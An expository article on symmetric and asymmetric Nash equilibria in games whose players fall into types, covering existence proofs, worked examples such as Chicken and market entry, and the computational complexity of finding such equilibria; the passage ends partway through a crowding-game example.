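# Symmetric and asymmetric equilibria in games with player types

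## Players, types and what it means to treat equals alike

In game theory, an equilibrium is symmetric when players in the same position use the same strategy, and asymmetric when some of them use different ones. The distinction matters when players start out alike, such as two drivers meeting on a narrow road, firms with equal costs deciding whether to enter a market, or bidders who know equally little about one another. Although the rules of such a game favour nobody, one player may give way in a stable outcome while an identical player does not. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern discussed symmetry among players at length in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which founded the field. John Nash took up the subject a few years later, along with the equilibrium concept now named after him.

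### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players, a set of feasible actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. A pure strategy picks one action. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and the player chooses at random according to those probabilities. When outcomes are random, players compare strategies by their average payoff. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that players choose "without collaboration or communication", so their random choices are statistically independent.

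A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

The game of Chicken illustrates all of this. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The payoffs below come from *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Each cell lists the row driver's payoff first and the column driver's second.

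| | Column driver swerves | Column driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row driver goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the other driver goes straight, swerving is the best reply, since −1 is better than −10. If the other driver swerves, going straight is the best reply, since 1 is better than 0. So there are two equilibria in pure strategies, and both are asymmetric. In one, the row driver swerves and the column driver goes straight, and in the other the roles are reversed. The two cells in which the drivers act alike are not equilibria, because either driver would gain by switching.

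In a third equilibrium, both drivers swerve with probability 0.9. Against a driver who does this, swerving gives an average payoff of 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, and going straight gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1. Because these payoffs are equal, any mixture of the two actions is a best reply, including swerving with probability 0.9. Each driver's average payoff in this equilibrium is therefore −0.1 (the paper prints the figure without its minus sign).

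That is a poor result compared with the 1 that a driver gets in the better of the two pure equilibria. But Tewolde and colleagues point out that if each driver looks for an asymmetric equilibrium and chooses the one that suits them best, both go straight and each gets −10.

### When two players count as equals

Two players are of the same type if they meet two conditions. They must have the same feasible actions, and whenever they trade actions while everyone else's actions stay the same, they must also trade payoffs while everyone else's payoffs stay the same. The two drivers in Chicken are of the same type. When the row driver swerves and the column driver goes straight, they get −1 and 1 respectively; when they trade actions, they get 1 and −1.

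The first test detects differences that a comparison of payoffs can miss. Suppose two firms with the same costs are considering the same market. A lone entrant earns 3, two entrants lose 1 each, and a firm that stays out gets 0. If both firms hold a licence to enter, they are the same type. If the second firm has no licence, it can only stay out, which leaves two possible combinations of actions. When both firms stay out, each gets 0, so swapping them changes nothing. When the first firm enters, there is no mirror image to compare, because the second firm cannot enter. A test of payoffs alone, limited to combinations that can occur, would therefore treat the two firms as equals.

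Yet the second firm cannot copy the licensed firm, because the only strategy they share is staying out. If both stay out, the licensed firm gains 3 by entering, so in the only equilibrium it enters and the second firm stays out. This is consistent with treating equals alike, because the firms are of different types. A modeller could instead allow the second firm to enter but impose a ruinous fine if it does. Both firms would then have the same actions, but swapping the firms would change the payoffs, so they would still be of different types.

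If swapping players 1 and 2 leaves the game unchanged, and so does swapping players 2 and 3, then so does swapping players 1 and 3, because it has the same effect as swapping 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Types therefore divide the players into groups that do not overlap, and any rearrangement of players within a group leaves the game unchanged. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2019) motivate *Structural Relations of Symmetry among Players in Strategic Games* with a three-player game in which player 1 can be swapped with player 2 but not with player 3. Players 1 and 2 are therefore one type, and player 3 is another.

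Nash used a wider notion of symmetry, in which actions can be relabeled along with the players. The standard example is Matching Pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If we exchange the players and also swap heads and tails for one of them, the game stays the same. Exchanging the players alone changes the game, because one is trying to match and the other to avoid matching, so they are different types by the two tests above.

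### Equal strategies, unequal actions

A profile is type-symmetric if all players of the same type use the same strategy, pure or mixed. An equilibrium is asymmetric if at least two players of the same type use different strategies. Both definitions concern strategies, so players of the same type can take different actions even in a type-symmetric equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, the two drivers use the same strategy but draw their actions separately. Both swerve in 81% of encounters, both go straight in 1%, and only one swerves in the remaining 18%. An observer who saw just one encounter of this last kind could not distinguish it from an asymmetric equilibrium. Over many encounters the observer could, because under the mixed strategy the driver who swerves changes at random.

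Asymmetric equilibria also come in sets. Plan (2017), in *Symmetric n-player games*, proves that if a reshuffling of the players preserves a game, it also turns any equilibrium into an equilibrium. A player who takes another's place faces the same choices and payoffs the other faced, so if the other could not gain by changing strategy, neither can the player who takes that place.

One of Plan's examples has three players who each choose left or right. If all three choose the same side, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the odd one out gets 1 and the other two lose a half each. The first player going left and the other two going right is an equilibrium, because the first already gets the highest possible payoff and either of the others would still lose a half by moving left. All three players are the same type, so there is a matching equilibrium with the second player as the odd one out, and another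 with the third. Plan calls a game fair if any payoff one player gets in some equilibrium is a payoff every other player gets in some equilibrium. This definition applies across the whole set of equilibria, so the game is fair even though two players lose a half in whichever of these equilibria is played.

If a game has exactly one equilibrium, that equilibrium is type-symmetric. Otherwise, two players of the same type would use different strategies, and swapping those strategies would produce a second equilibrium.

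### Total and weak symmetry

If all the players are of one type, every reordering of them preserves the game. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called such a game totally symmetric, though most later authors just say "symmetric". A game can look the same to every player without being totally symmetric, but only if it has three or more players.

Plan shows this with firms that set prices. Each firm picks a price between 0 and 1, and production costs nothing, so profit is price times demand. In one version, a firm's demand is 1, minus its own price, plus the average price of all the other firms. Any two firms can trade places without changing the game, so it is totally symmetric. In the other version, a simplified form of Salop's 1979 model, the firms stand in a circle and the average covers only the two adjacent firms.

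Suppose there are five firms on the circle, and firms 1 and 2 swap prices. Firm 5 is between firms 4 and 1, so its neighbour now charges firm 2's old price instead of firm 1's, and firm 5's profit changes. Firms 1 and 2 therefore fail the exchange test, as does every other pair. But if all five firms move one step around the circle together, each keeps the same neighbours and the game is unchanged. Plan calls such a game weakly symmetric, meaning that for any two players, some reordering of *all* the players puts the first in the second's place and preserves the payoffs. By the exchange test, the five firms are five different types, although no firm has a better position than another.

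With two or three firms, the circle and the ordinary market are the same game. With five or more, no two firms on the circle can trade places. Plan writes that this holds for four or more, but with four, firms on opposite sides have the same two neighbours and can trade places, so the circle has two types.

Three players are enough if influence runs one way round. In Plan's circular Prisoner's Dilemma each player chooses 0 or 1. Choosing 1 costs the player 1 and gives 2 to one particular other player:

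- player 1 gets −a₁ + 2a₂
- player 2 gets −a₂ + 2a₃
- player 3 gets −a₃ + 2a₁

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the three choices. As in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone does best by choosing 0 whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all chose 1. Suppose now that only player 3 chooses 1. Players 1 and 2 have both chosen 0, so trading their actions changes nothing, and if they were equals they would have to receive the same payoff. They receive 0 and 2. No two of the three can trade places, so they are three types, yet moving everyone one step round preserves the game. Plan suggests reading it as a story about nations along the equator, each downwind of one neighbour. (The payoffs then require 1 to stand for cutting pollution, although Plan's text labels it "pollute".)

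Plan proves that a game is totally symmetric exactly when it is weakly symmetric and anonymous. In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on which actions the others take, but not on who takes which. Many results need only weak symmetry. For example, every finite weakly symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same mixed strategy.

Results on when players *must* act alike depend more on the kind of symmetry. Suppose each player in a totally symmetric game chooses a number, and the gain from a higher number grows as the others choose higher ones. Two players cannot then choose different numbers in a pure equilibrium. If they did, the player with the lower number would face a rival with a higher one, while everyone else's choices would be the same for both, so that player should want a number at least as high as the rival's. This argument fails on a circle, where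 the two players have different neighbours. Plan shows that four players on a circle, all with this same incentive, can have an equilibrium in which they choose 1, 3, 2 and 4. However, Taylor (2026), in *Symmetries in Network Games*, finds that agents in the same network position must take the same action if the equilibrium is unique, and also in the highest and lowest equilibria if there are several.

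### A slip in a standard definition

A formula for total symmetry has to specify where each player moves and which action moves with that player. In a widely read 1986 paper on games with discontinuous payoffs, Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin tracked the actions incorrectly, and many later papers repeat their formula.

Three players are enough to see the error. Let x, y and z be their actions, and move player 1 into player 2's place, 2 into 3's and 3 into 1's. The correct condition is u₂(x, y, z) = u₁(y, z, x), where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs of players 1 and 2. Both sides give the payoff of the player who takes action y. Dasgupta and Maskin's version amounts to u₁(x, y, z) = u₂(y, z, x). Here the player on the left takes x and the player on the right takes z, so their payoffs need not agree.

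A three-player game in *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (Ham, 2013) illustrates this. Each player chooses *a* or *b*. If all choose *a*, everyone gets 1. If only one chooses *b*, that player gets 3 and the other two get 2. If two choose *b*, they get 5 each and the third gets 4. If all choose *b*, everyone gets 6. The payoffs don't depend on the players' names, so the game is totally symmetric. Yet, as Ham points out, the 1986 formula requires player 1's payoff when only player 1 chooses *b*, which is 3, to equal player 2's payoff when only player 3 chooses *b*, which is 2.

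So the formula excludes games that it ought to admit. How many it excludes is clear from a proof by Tohmé and Viglizzo, which for three players runs as follows:

u₁(x, y, z) = u₃(z, y, x) = u₃(y, z, x) = u₂(x, y, z)

The first step exchanges players 1 and 3, and the second exchanges players 1 and 2 while leaving player 3 in place. Both steps are valid in any totally symmetric game. The third step moves all three players at once and holds only under the faulty formula. Together, the steps imply that players 1 and 2 receive the same payoff whatever anyone does, and the same argument works for any pair in any game with three or more players. Under the faulty formula, three identical firms competing for customers would therefore not count as a symmetric game.

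Plan notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern had warned against this formula in a footnote, and that Dasgupta and Maskin's companion paper makes clear that they did not mean to assume identical payoffs. The error is harmless with two players, because the only way to rearrange them is to swap them, and a swap is its own inverse. It is also harmless in the exchange test for types, which uses only swaps.

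### Types that everyone knows and types that only one player knows

The word "type" has an older and more common use in economics. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967), John Harsanyi analysed games in which players do not know each other's preferences by modelling each player as one of several possible types. Econlib describes a type as a set of preferences together with beliefs about the other players' types. At an auction, for example, a bidder's type could be what a painting is worth to them. Such a type is private, meaning that the bidder knows it and the others can only assign probabilities to it.

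A type, as the two tests define it, is public, since anyone who knows the rules can work it out. Two bidders can share a public type even when one privately values the painting at 60 and the other at 90, because they are allowed the same bids and their values are drawn from the same distribution. A strategy in such a game is a rule that gives a bid for every value the bidder might have. Treating the two bidders alike means giving them the same rule, though they will usually bid different amounts because their values differ.

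### Can, must, cannot

Nash's existence theorem guarantees that a finite game has an equilibrium in which players of the same type use the same strategy, provided mixed strategies are allowed. Without mixed strategies, such an equilibrium may not exist, as in Chicken, where the drivers have no symmetric equilibrium. Theorists often want a symmetric equilibrium to exist. Plan quotes the economist David Kreps, who thought that both analysts and players might find asymmetric equilibria of a symmetric game "somewhat unintuitive".

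Whether *every* equilibrium must treat equals alike is a separate question, and in Chicken the answer is no. In a 2017 paper on symmetric games, Hefti asks whether identical firms in a market must act the same way in all equilibria. An economist who solves only for the symmetric equilibrium assumes that they must.

Equals cannot be treated alike when a game has equilibria but all of them are asymmetric. Chicken is such a game, but only if mixed strategies are banned. *Symmetric games with only asymmetric equilibria* (2023) constructs two-player games that have no symmetric equilibrium even when players may use mixed strategies, a possibility Fey first demonstrated in 2012.

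## Four firms of two kinds: why finite games have a type-symmetric equilibrium

Four firms simultaneously and independently decide whether to enter a market. Two are strong and would each earn 7 as the only entrant. The other two are weak and would each earn 5. Every entrant loses 2 for each other firm that enters, and a firm that stays out gets 0. All four firms have the same two actions, but the strong and weak firms have different payoffs, so they are two types.

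A strong firm enters whatever the others do, because even with all three rivals in the market it earns 7 − 6 = 1. Each weak firm can therefore count on two strong rivals, which leaves it 5 − 4 = 1 if the other weak firm stays out and 5 − 6 = −1 if the other weak firm enters. The weak firms face this game:

| | Weak firm 2 stays out | Weak firm 2 enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak firm 1 stays out** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
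| **Weak firm 1 enters** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

If both weak firms stay out, either would gain 1 by entering, and if both enter, either would save 1 by staying out. So exactly one weak firm enters in each pure equilibrium, and there are two such equilibria.

In a type-symmetric equilibrium, the weak firms have to randomise. If each enters with probability w, a weak firm's expected payoff from entering is (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w. This is positive when w is below 1/2, so a weak firm would do better to enter every time, and negative when w is above 1/2, so it would do better never to enter. The two actions are equally good only at w = 1/2, so this is the only type-symmetric equilibrium.

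| Equilibrium | Each strong firm | Weak firm 1 | Weak firm 2 | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only weak firm 1 enters | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Only weak firm 2 enters | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Each weak firm enters with probability 1/2 (averages) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The strong firms earn 3 on average in all three equilibria, although in the type-symmetric one they get 5, 3 or 1, depending on how many weak firms enter. Treating the weak firms equally lowers their combined profit. A quarter of the time neither enters, and they miss a profit of 1 that one of them could have earned. Another quarter of the time both enter and each loses 1. Each weak firm earns 0 on average, the same as the weak firm that stays out in a pure equilibrium. Compared with either pure equilibrium, no firm does better on average and one weak firm does worse.

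### One strategy for each type

Every game with finitely many players and actions has a type-symmetric equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof has four steps, and the four firms can illustrate each one.

We first assign one mixed strategy to each type. For the firms, an assignment is a pair (s, w), where s is the probability that a strong firm enters and w is the probability that a weak firm does. The possible assignments fill a square with sides of length 1. This reduces the number of unknown probabilities from four to two, and there would still be two with a hundred firms of each type.

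Second, check that players of the same type have the same best replies. Take two players, i and j, of one type, who both use the strategy x. Player i faces j using x, together with everyone else. Player j faces i using x, together with the same everyone else. In symbols, for any action a,

uᵢ(a, x, z) = uⱼ(x, a, z)

where the first place is for i's strategy, the second for j's, and z stands for the strategies of all the other players. The equality holds because exchanging two players of the same type leaves the game unchanged. An action therefore earns i exactly what it would earn j, and whatever is best for one is best for the other.

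The third step is to match each assignment with each type's best replies to it. If the firms use (s, w), a weak firm expects to meet 2s strong rivals and w weak ones, so its expected payoff from entering is 5 − 4s − 2w. Its best reply is to enter if this is positive and to stay out if it is negative; if it is zero, every probability of entering is a best reply. A strong firm's expected payoff from entering is 7 − 2s − 4w, which is at least 1, so its best reply is always to enter.

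Fourth, find an assignment that is among the best replies to itself. If everyone follows such an assignment, nobody can gain by deviating, so it is an equilibrium, and it is type-symmetric by construction. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem of 1941 guarantees that one exists if certain conditions hold:

- **The set of assignments is convex and compact.** It is convex because the average of any two assignments is another assignment. It is compact because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, endpoints included.
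- **Every assignment has a best reply.** With finitely many actions, at least one of them pays the most.
- **The best replies to an assignment form a convex set.** If two strategies both give the highest payoff, so does any mixture of them.
- **The best replies have a closed graph.** Suppose a sequence of assignments approaches a limit, and a sequence of best replies to them approaches a limit too. Then the second limit has to be a best reply to the first. It is, because average payoffs change continuously with the probabilities. A strategy that is at least as good as every alternative all along the sequence cannot become worse than one of them at the limit.

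The weak firms illustrate the theorem. When s = 1, a weak firm's best reply is 1 if w is below 1/2 and 0 if w is above 1/2. At w = 1/2 every probability is a best reply, so on a graph of the reply against w, a vertical line joins the two pieces. An equilibrium is a point where the reply equals w, which is where the graph meets the diagonal. The vertical line meets it at w = 1/2. If firms could not randomise, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal.

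Plan uses this argument for games in which every player faces the same problem and calls the shared set of best replies the "diagonal" best-reply correspondence. With several types, each type has its own set of best replies, and the fixed point must assign every type a strategy from its own set.

### Nash's theorem on symmetries

Nash had proved a broader result in 1951, that every finite game has an equilibrium that *all* of its symmetries leave unchanged. These include symmetries that relabel actions, as in Matching Pennies, as well as those that only swap players of the same type. Such a swap leaves a strategy profile unchanged only if the two players use the same strategy, so Nash's equilibrium is type-symmetric.

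Nash's proof uses a rule for adjusting each player's mixed strategy. An action's gain is how much more the player would get from it than from the current mixed strategy, or zero if the player would get less. The rule adds each action's gain to its probability, then divides the results by 1 plus the sum of the gains so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

Suppose both strong firms enter and each weak firm enters with probability 0.2. A weak firm's expected payoff is 0.6 if it enters and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 under its current strategy, so the gain from entering is 0.48. The rule changes its probability of entering to (0.2 + 0.48) / 1.48, or about 0.46. At a probability of 1/2, neither action offers a gain, so the rule leaves the probability unchanged.

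The profiles that the rule leaves unchanged are exactly the equilibria. At an equilibrium there are no gains to add, so the rule changes nothing. Conversely, suppose the rule leaves a profile unchanged. Each player uses at least one action whose payoff is no higher than the player's average, so that action has zero gain. If any other action had a positive gain, the rule would divide the zero-gain action's probability by a number above 1, and the profile would change. So no action offers a gain, and the profile is an equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which covers continuous functions from a compact convex set to itself, guarantees that an unchanged profile exists.

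To get a symmetric equilibrium, Nash applies Brouwer's theorem only to the profiles that every symmetry leaves unchanged. At least one such profile exists, since every player can choose each of their actions with equal probability. The set of these profiles is closed, and it is convex because the average of two of them is another. The adjustment rule depends only on payoffs and probabilities, not on players' names, so it keeps symmetric profiles symmetric. For example, the weak firms both moved from 0.2 to 0.46.

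Nash's condition is stricter than type symmetry. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which two players of the same type each name a colour. Each gets 10 if both name red, 12 if both name yellow, both name blue or both name green, and nothing if the colours differ. "Both name yellow" is a type-symmetric equilibrium, but yellow and blue are interchangeable, and swapping them turns it into "both name blue", so Nash's condition rules it out. An equilibrium that respects every symmetry must give yellow, blue and green equal probabilities. The best such equilibrium is for both to name red, which gives each 10, since mixing equally over the other three colours gives each an average of 4.

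The two conditions also differ for the five firms on a circle, if they choose from a finite list of prices. Nash's condition requires all five to use the same strategy, but type symmetry doesn't restrict their strategies because each firm is its own type.

### What the proof needs

The argument has four main premises: strategy sets are convex, strategy sets are compact, payoffs are continuous, and players of the same type have the same feasible actions. The first three hold when players randomise over a finite list of actions. Randomising also makes a player's average payoff linear in that player's own probabilities, so a mixture of two best replies is also a best reply.

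The last premise is part of the definition of a type. The proof uses it at the start, when it assigns one strategy to all players of a type. If weak firm 2 had no licence to enter, it would be a third type, and in the resulting equilibrium the strong firms and weak firm 1 would enter.

Players sometimes don't need to randomise if their actions already form a convex set, such as all the prices between 0 and 1. Cheng, Reeves and colleagues (2004), in *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games*, prove that a symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies if the strategy sets are compact and convex and the payoffs are continuous and quasiconcave. When the action is a single number, quasiconcave means that a player's payoff never falls and then rises again as they increase that number. The best replies then form an interval, which is convex, as Kakutani's theorem requires. The proof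 doesn't apply when payoffs jump or strategy sets are not compact, and *Symmetric games with only asymmetric equilibria* shows that the conclusion can fail too.

### Equilibria without random choices

Without mixed strategies, the four-firm game has no type-symmetric equilibrium, but it still has its two asymmetric ones. Similarly, a totally symmetric game with two actions may have no symmetric pure equilibrium, but Cheng and colleagues prove that it always has at least one pure equilibrium.

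The reason is easiest to see if everyone starts outside the market and players enter one at a time until the next player would not gain by entering. The players still outside then have no reason to enter. Those inside have no reason to leave, because the last to enter gained by entering and they are all in the same position. If every player ends up entering, that is also an equilibrium.

This argument requires all the players to be of one type, since otherwise we could infer nothing about the others from the last entrant's gain. Matching Pennies has two actions and two types, and it has no pure equilibrium.

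Total symmetry also makes these equilibria quick to find. With two actions and n players, only the number of players who choose each action matters, so there are n + 1 cases to check instead of 2ⁿ. Brandt, Fischer and Holzer show that finding pure equilibria in symmetric games remains efficient for any fixed number of actions.

With three actions, a pure equilibrium may not exist. Rock-paper-scissors is totally symmetric, yet whatever the two players choose, at least one would want to switch. The loser would switch to the action that beats the winner's, and after a tie each player would switch to the action that beats the one they both chose.

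Iimura and Watanabe (2012), in *Existence of a pure strategy equilibrium in finite symmetric games*, attribute the failure to the shape of the payoffs. However the three actions are ordered, the middle one loses to some action, and against that action it gives a lower payoff than either of its neighbours. The payoff therefore falls and then rises along the order.

Iimura and Watanabe prove that a totally symmetric game has a pure equilibrium if the actions are consecutive whole numbers and the payoffs are "integrally concave". Roughly, this means that payoffs bend downwards, as a concave function does, when any player's action changes. Every two-action game meets the condition, so Cheng and colleagues' theorem is a special case. In the equilibrium they construct, no two players' actions differ by more than one step, however many actions there are. Their method needs at most 4(m + n − 1) evaluations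 of the payoff function for n players with m actions each, or 596 for a hundred players with fifty actions each. They concede that their condition is "a bit too strong", because it restricts how a player's payoff responds to other players' actions as well as to the player's own.

Total symmetry matters here as well. Ham (2011), in *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games*, gives a three-player, two-action game that is weakly symmetric (it looks the same to all three players) but has no pure equilibrium. Call the actions 0 and 1. Whatever player 2 does, player 1 gains 2 by switching from 0 to 1 if player 3 chooses 0, but loses 4 if player 3 chooses 1. So player 1 wants to differ from player 3, and likewise player 2 from player 1 and player 3 from player 2.

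With only two actions, the players cannot all succeed. If player 1 differs from player 3, and player 2 differs from player 1, then players 2 and 3 have chosen the same action, and player 3 wants to switch. In the only equilibrium, each player mixes, choosing action 0 with probability 2/3. The expected gain from switching to action 1 (2 × 2/3) then equals the expected loss (4 × 1/3).

### Turning any two-player game into a symmetric one

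Any two-player game can be recast as a symmetric one, so symmetric games are a larger and less well-behaved class than they might seem. Griesmer, Hoffman and Robinson (1963), in *On Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, show how to do this so that a symmetric equilibrium of the new game yields an equilibrium of the original. Two earlier methods date from 1950, one by George Brown and John von Neumann and the other by David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker.

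In the standard construction, each player chooses a role as well as an action. If one chooses to be the row player and the other the column player, they play the original game. If both choose the same role, both get 0. The original game's payoffs must all be positive, which can be arranged by adding a large enough constant to each. The two players now have the same options and payoffs, so they are of one type even if the roles are very different.

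In one version of Matching Pennies, the winner gets 3 and the loser gets 1. If players also choose their roles, each has four options, since each can be the matcher or the mismatcher and can show heads or tails. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses each option with probability 1/4. Heads and tails are equally likely when a player chooses to be the matcher, so the matcher in the original game plays each with probability 1/2. If one role had a higher payoff, players would choose it more often, until the risk of both choosing it cancelled its advantage.

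The new game also has an asymmetric equilibrium in which one player always takes the first role and the other always takes the second. Each player then gets 2 on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, each gets 1 on average, because half the time they choose the same role and get nothing.

Because of this construction, a fast general method for finding symmetric equilibria of symmetric games would also find equilibria of all two-player games. Here "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game, which computer scientists call polynomial time. They know of no such method. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. This class consists of search problems in which a fixed-point argument, or an equivalent one, guarantees that a solution exists but doesn't give a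 fast way to find it.

Allowing asymmetric equilibria does not make the search easier in general. *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (Bilò and Mavronicolas, 2019) proves that finding any equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game is PPAD-hard, even if every payoff is 0 or 1. Some researchers therefore look for fast ways to find approximate equilibria, as in *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026).

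### Deciding whether an asymmetric equilibrium exists

A finite symmetric game always has a symmetric equilibrium, but it may not have an asymmetric one. In 2007, Christos Papadimitriou asked how hard it is to find an asymmetric equilibrium. Mehta, Vazirani and Yazdanbod (2014), in *Settling Some Open Problems on 2-Player Symmetric Nash Equilibria*, show that even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for two-player games. A proposed asymmetric equilibrium is easy to check, but no known method can quickly decide in every case whether one exists. The three researchers suggest that asymmetric equilibria matter in practice because two users who follow the same strategy may exhaust the same resource, for instance by visiting the same website.

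Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium, which was already known to be NP-complete. From any two-player game, they build a symmetric game that has an asymmetric equilibrium exactly when the original has at least two equilibria. A fast test for asymmetric equilibria would therefore also give a fast test for multiple equilibria in two-player games.

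The construction with roles will not do for this purpose, because even a game with a single equilibrium acquires an asymmetric one when the players split the roles between them. Mehta and colleagues need to stop players from committing to one role. They do it with a small symmetric game that has three actions. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
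| **Play 1** | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Play 2** | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Play 3** | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose the three actions with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, which gives every action an expected payoff of 12/7. Mehta and colleagues replace action 2 with all the actions of the original row player, and action 3 with those of the original column player. They then add the original payoffs, scaled down enough that they barely change the balance among the three groups.

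Both players must now use all three groups in any equilibrium, so neither can give up a role. They in effect play the original game twice, once with each player in the row role. If the original game has two equilibria, the players can follow one in the first copy and the other in the second, so their overall strategies differ. If it has only one, they must follow it in both copies, so their strategies are the same.

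Economists therefore have no fast test, valid for all games, for whether players of the same type use the same strategy in every equilibrium. A proof that a game has no asymmetric equilibria has to use specific features of its payoffs.

### Finding symmetries and respecting them

Players of the same type are easy to identify from a complete payoff table by swapping each pair of players in turn and comparing the entries. Tewolde and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method for finding every rearrangement of players that preserves the game when action names stay fixed, which covers cases like the firms on a circle.

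Symmetries that relabel actions are harder to find. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game has any symmetry, apart from leaving everything in place, is exactly as hard as the same problem for a network of points and links. They turn a network into a two-player game in which each player has one action per point. The payoffs depend only on whether the players choose the same point, two linked points or two unlinked points, so a symmetry of the game is a symmetry of the network. No polynomial-time method is known for the network problem, although the best known method comes close. If each player has at most some fixed number of actions, however, all the game's symmetries can be found in polynomial time.

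They then ask how much harder it is to find an equilibrium if it has to respect a given set of symmetries. The answer depends on the kind of game:

| Kind of game | Any equilibrium | An equilibrium that respects given symmetries |
|---|---|---|
| General | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Team game (all players get the same payoff) | Easy | CLS-complete |
| Two-player zero-sum game | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

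The symmetry requirement puts the problem in a harder class for team games but not for general games. Without the requirement, the players in a team game can look for the highest payoff in the table, as with "both name yellow" in the colour game. Under the requirement, they must instead find the best probabilities. If r is the probability of naming red, the colour game's average payoff is 10r² + 4(1 − r)². This example is easy to solve, but in general the problem is as hard as finding a point where gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction of improvement, comes to rest. Such problems make up the class CLS, and the hardest of them have no known polynomial-time solution.

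For two-player zero-sum games, Tewolde and colleagues can find an equilibrium that respects all the symmetries without first identifying the symmetries. The equilibria of such a game form a convex set, and exactly one of them has the smallest sum of squared probabilities. Any symmetry of the game turns this equilibrium into one with the same sum, so it must leave the equilibrium unchanged.

Symmetry also makes an equilibrium easier to find when interchangeable actions form only a few groups. If the number of groups stays below a fixed limit, an algorithm can find a symmetric equilibrium in polynomial time, up to a small error when there are more than two players. The four-firm game has four groups, because each of the two types can enter or stay out. Rock-paper-scissors has just one, so the only profile that respects all its symmetries has both players choosing each action with probability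 1/3.

With less symmetry, requiring equal treatment can make a simple problem difficult. Tewolde and colleagues take any symmetric two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1 and add one action. If both players choose it, they get −10 each, and if only one does, they both get 2. There is an obvious equilibrium in which exactly one player chooses the new action, and it gives both players the highest payoff available. In a symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses the new action with a probability between 1/13 and 1/7, and otherwise plays a symmetric equilibrium of the original game. Finding it requires solving the original game, which may be as hard as any problem in PPAD, and it gives each player an average payoff below 1.1 instead of 2.

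## Eight identical players choosing between two options: how far equals can differ

There is no fast general test for whether players of the same type use the same strategy in every equilibrium, but in some games the answer follows from how those players affect one another. Suppose eight identical players each choose option A or option B. If each player prefers the option that more of the others choose, all eight use the same strategy in every equilibrium. If each prefers the option that fewer of the others choose, there are more than three thousand equilibria, and all eight use the same strategy in only one of them.

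### Players who like company

In a conformity game where A and B are equally good, each player gains 1 for every other player who makes the same choice. A split of five players on A and three on B is not an equilibrium, because a player on B matches two others and would match five by switching.

No other split is an equilibrium either. If a player on B moves to A, the group there grows by one, so the newcomer earns 1 more than each player on A earns now. A player on B will therefore stay only if B pays at least 1 more than A. By the same reasoning, a player on A will stay only if A pays at least 1 more than B. These conditions cannot both hold, so in a pure equilibrium all eight choose the same option.

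The argument still works if A is inherently better than B or if players of other types are present, because both affect players of the same type equally. If each companion adds a to a player's payoff on option A and b on option B, the two conditions together require a + b ≤ 0. Players of the same type therefore choose the same option whenever a + b is positive, even if a or b is negative.

Mixed strategies don't help them to differ. Let players i and j choose A with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ. Player i's expected gain from choosing A instead of B is

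D + (a + b)pⱼ

and player j's is D + (a + b)pᵢ, where D covers everything that is the same for both, including the behaviour of the other six. Suppose a + b is positive and pᵢ is larger than pⱼ. Then j gains more from A than i does. Since i sometimes chooses A, i's gain cannot be negative, so j's must be positive. But in that case j would choose A every time, and pᵢ could not be larger than pⱼ.

The eight-player game therefore has only three equilibria: all players choose A, all choose B, or all choose each option with probability 1/2. Each player earns 7 in the first two and 3.5 on average in the third.

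Soeiro (2012), in *Influence of individual decisions in competitive market policies*, calls a pure strategy profile "cohesive" if all players of each type choose the same option and "disparate" if some type splits. Players who like company can split only if their tastes differ enough, and Soeiro (2017), in *Social and economic games*, calculates how much they must differ. If one player settles on A and another on B, and each companion is worth 1, the first player's preference for A and the second's preference for B must add up to at least 2.

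### Players who dislike company

Now suppose each player loses 1 for every other player who chooses the same option. This is a crowding game, and it has several kinds of equilibria.

In one equilibrium, four players choose A and four choose B. Each player shares an option with three others and would share with four after switching. In another, all eight choose A with probability 1/2, so each expects 3.5 others on either option and has no reason to prefer one. This second equilibrium is the type-symmetric one that Nash's theorem guarantees.

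In a third, three players always choose A, two always choose B, and the remaining three choose A with probability 1/4. The next table shows how many others each player can expect to meet.

| | Others on A | Others on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Each of the three who choose A** | 2 + 3 × 1/4 = 2.75 | 2 + 3 × 3/4 = 4.25 |
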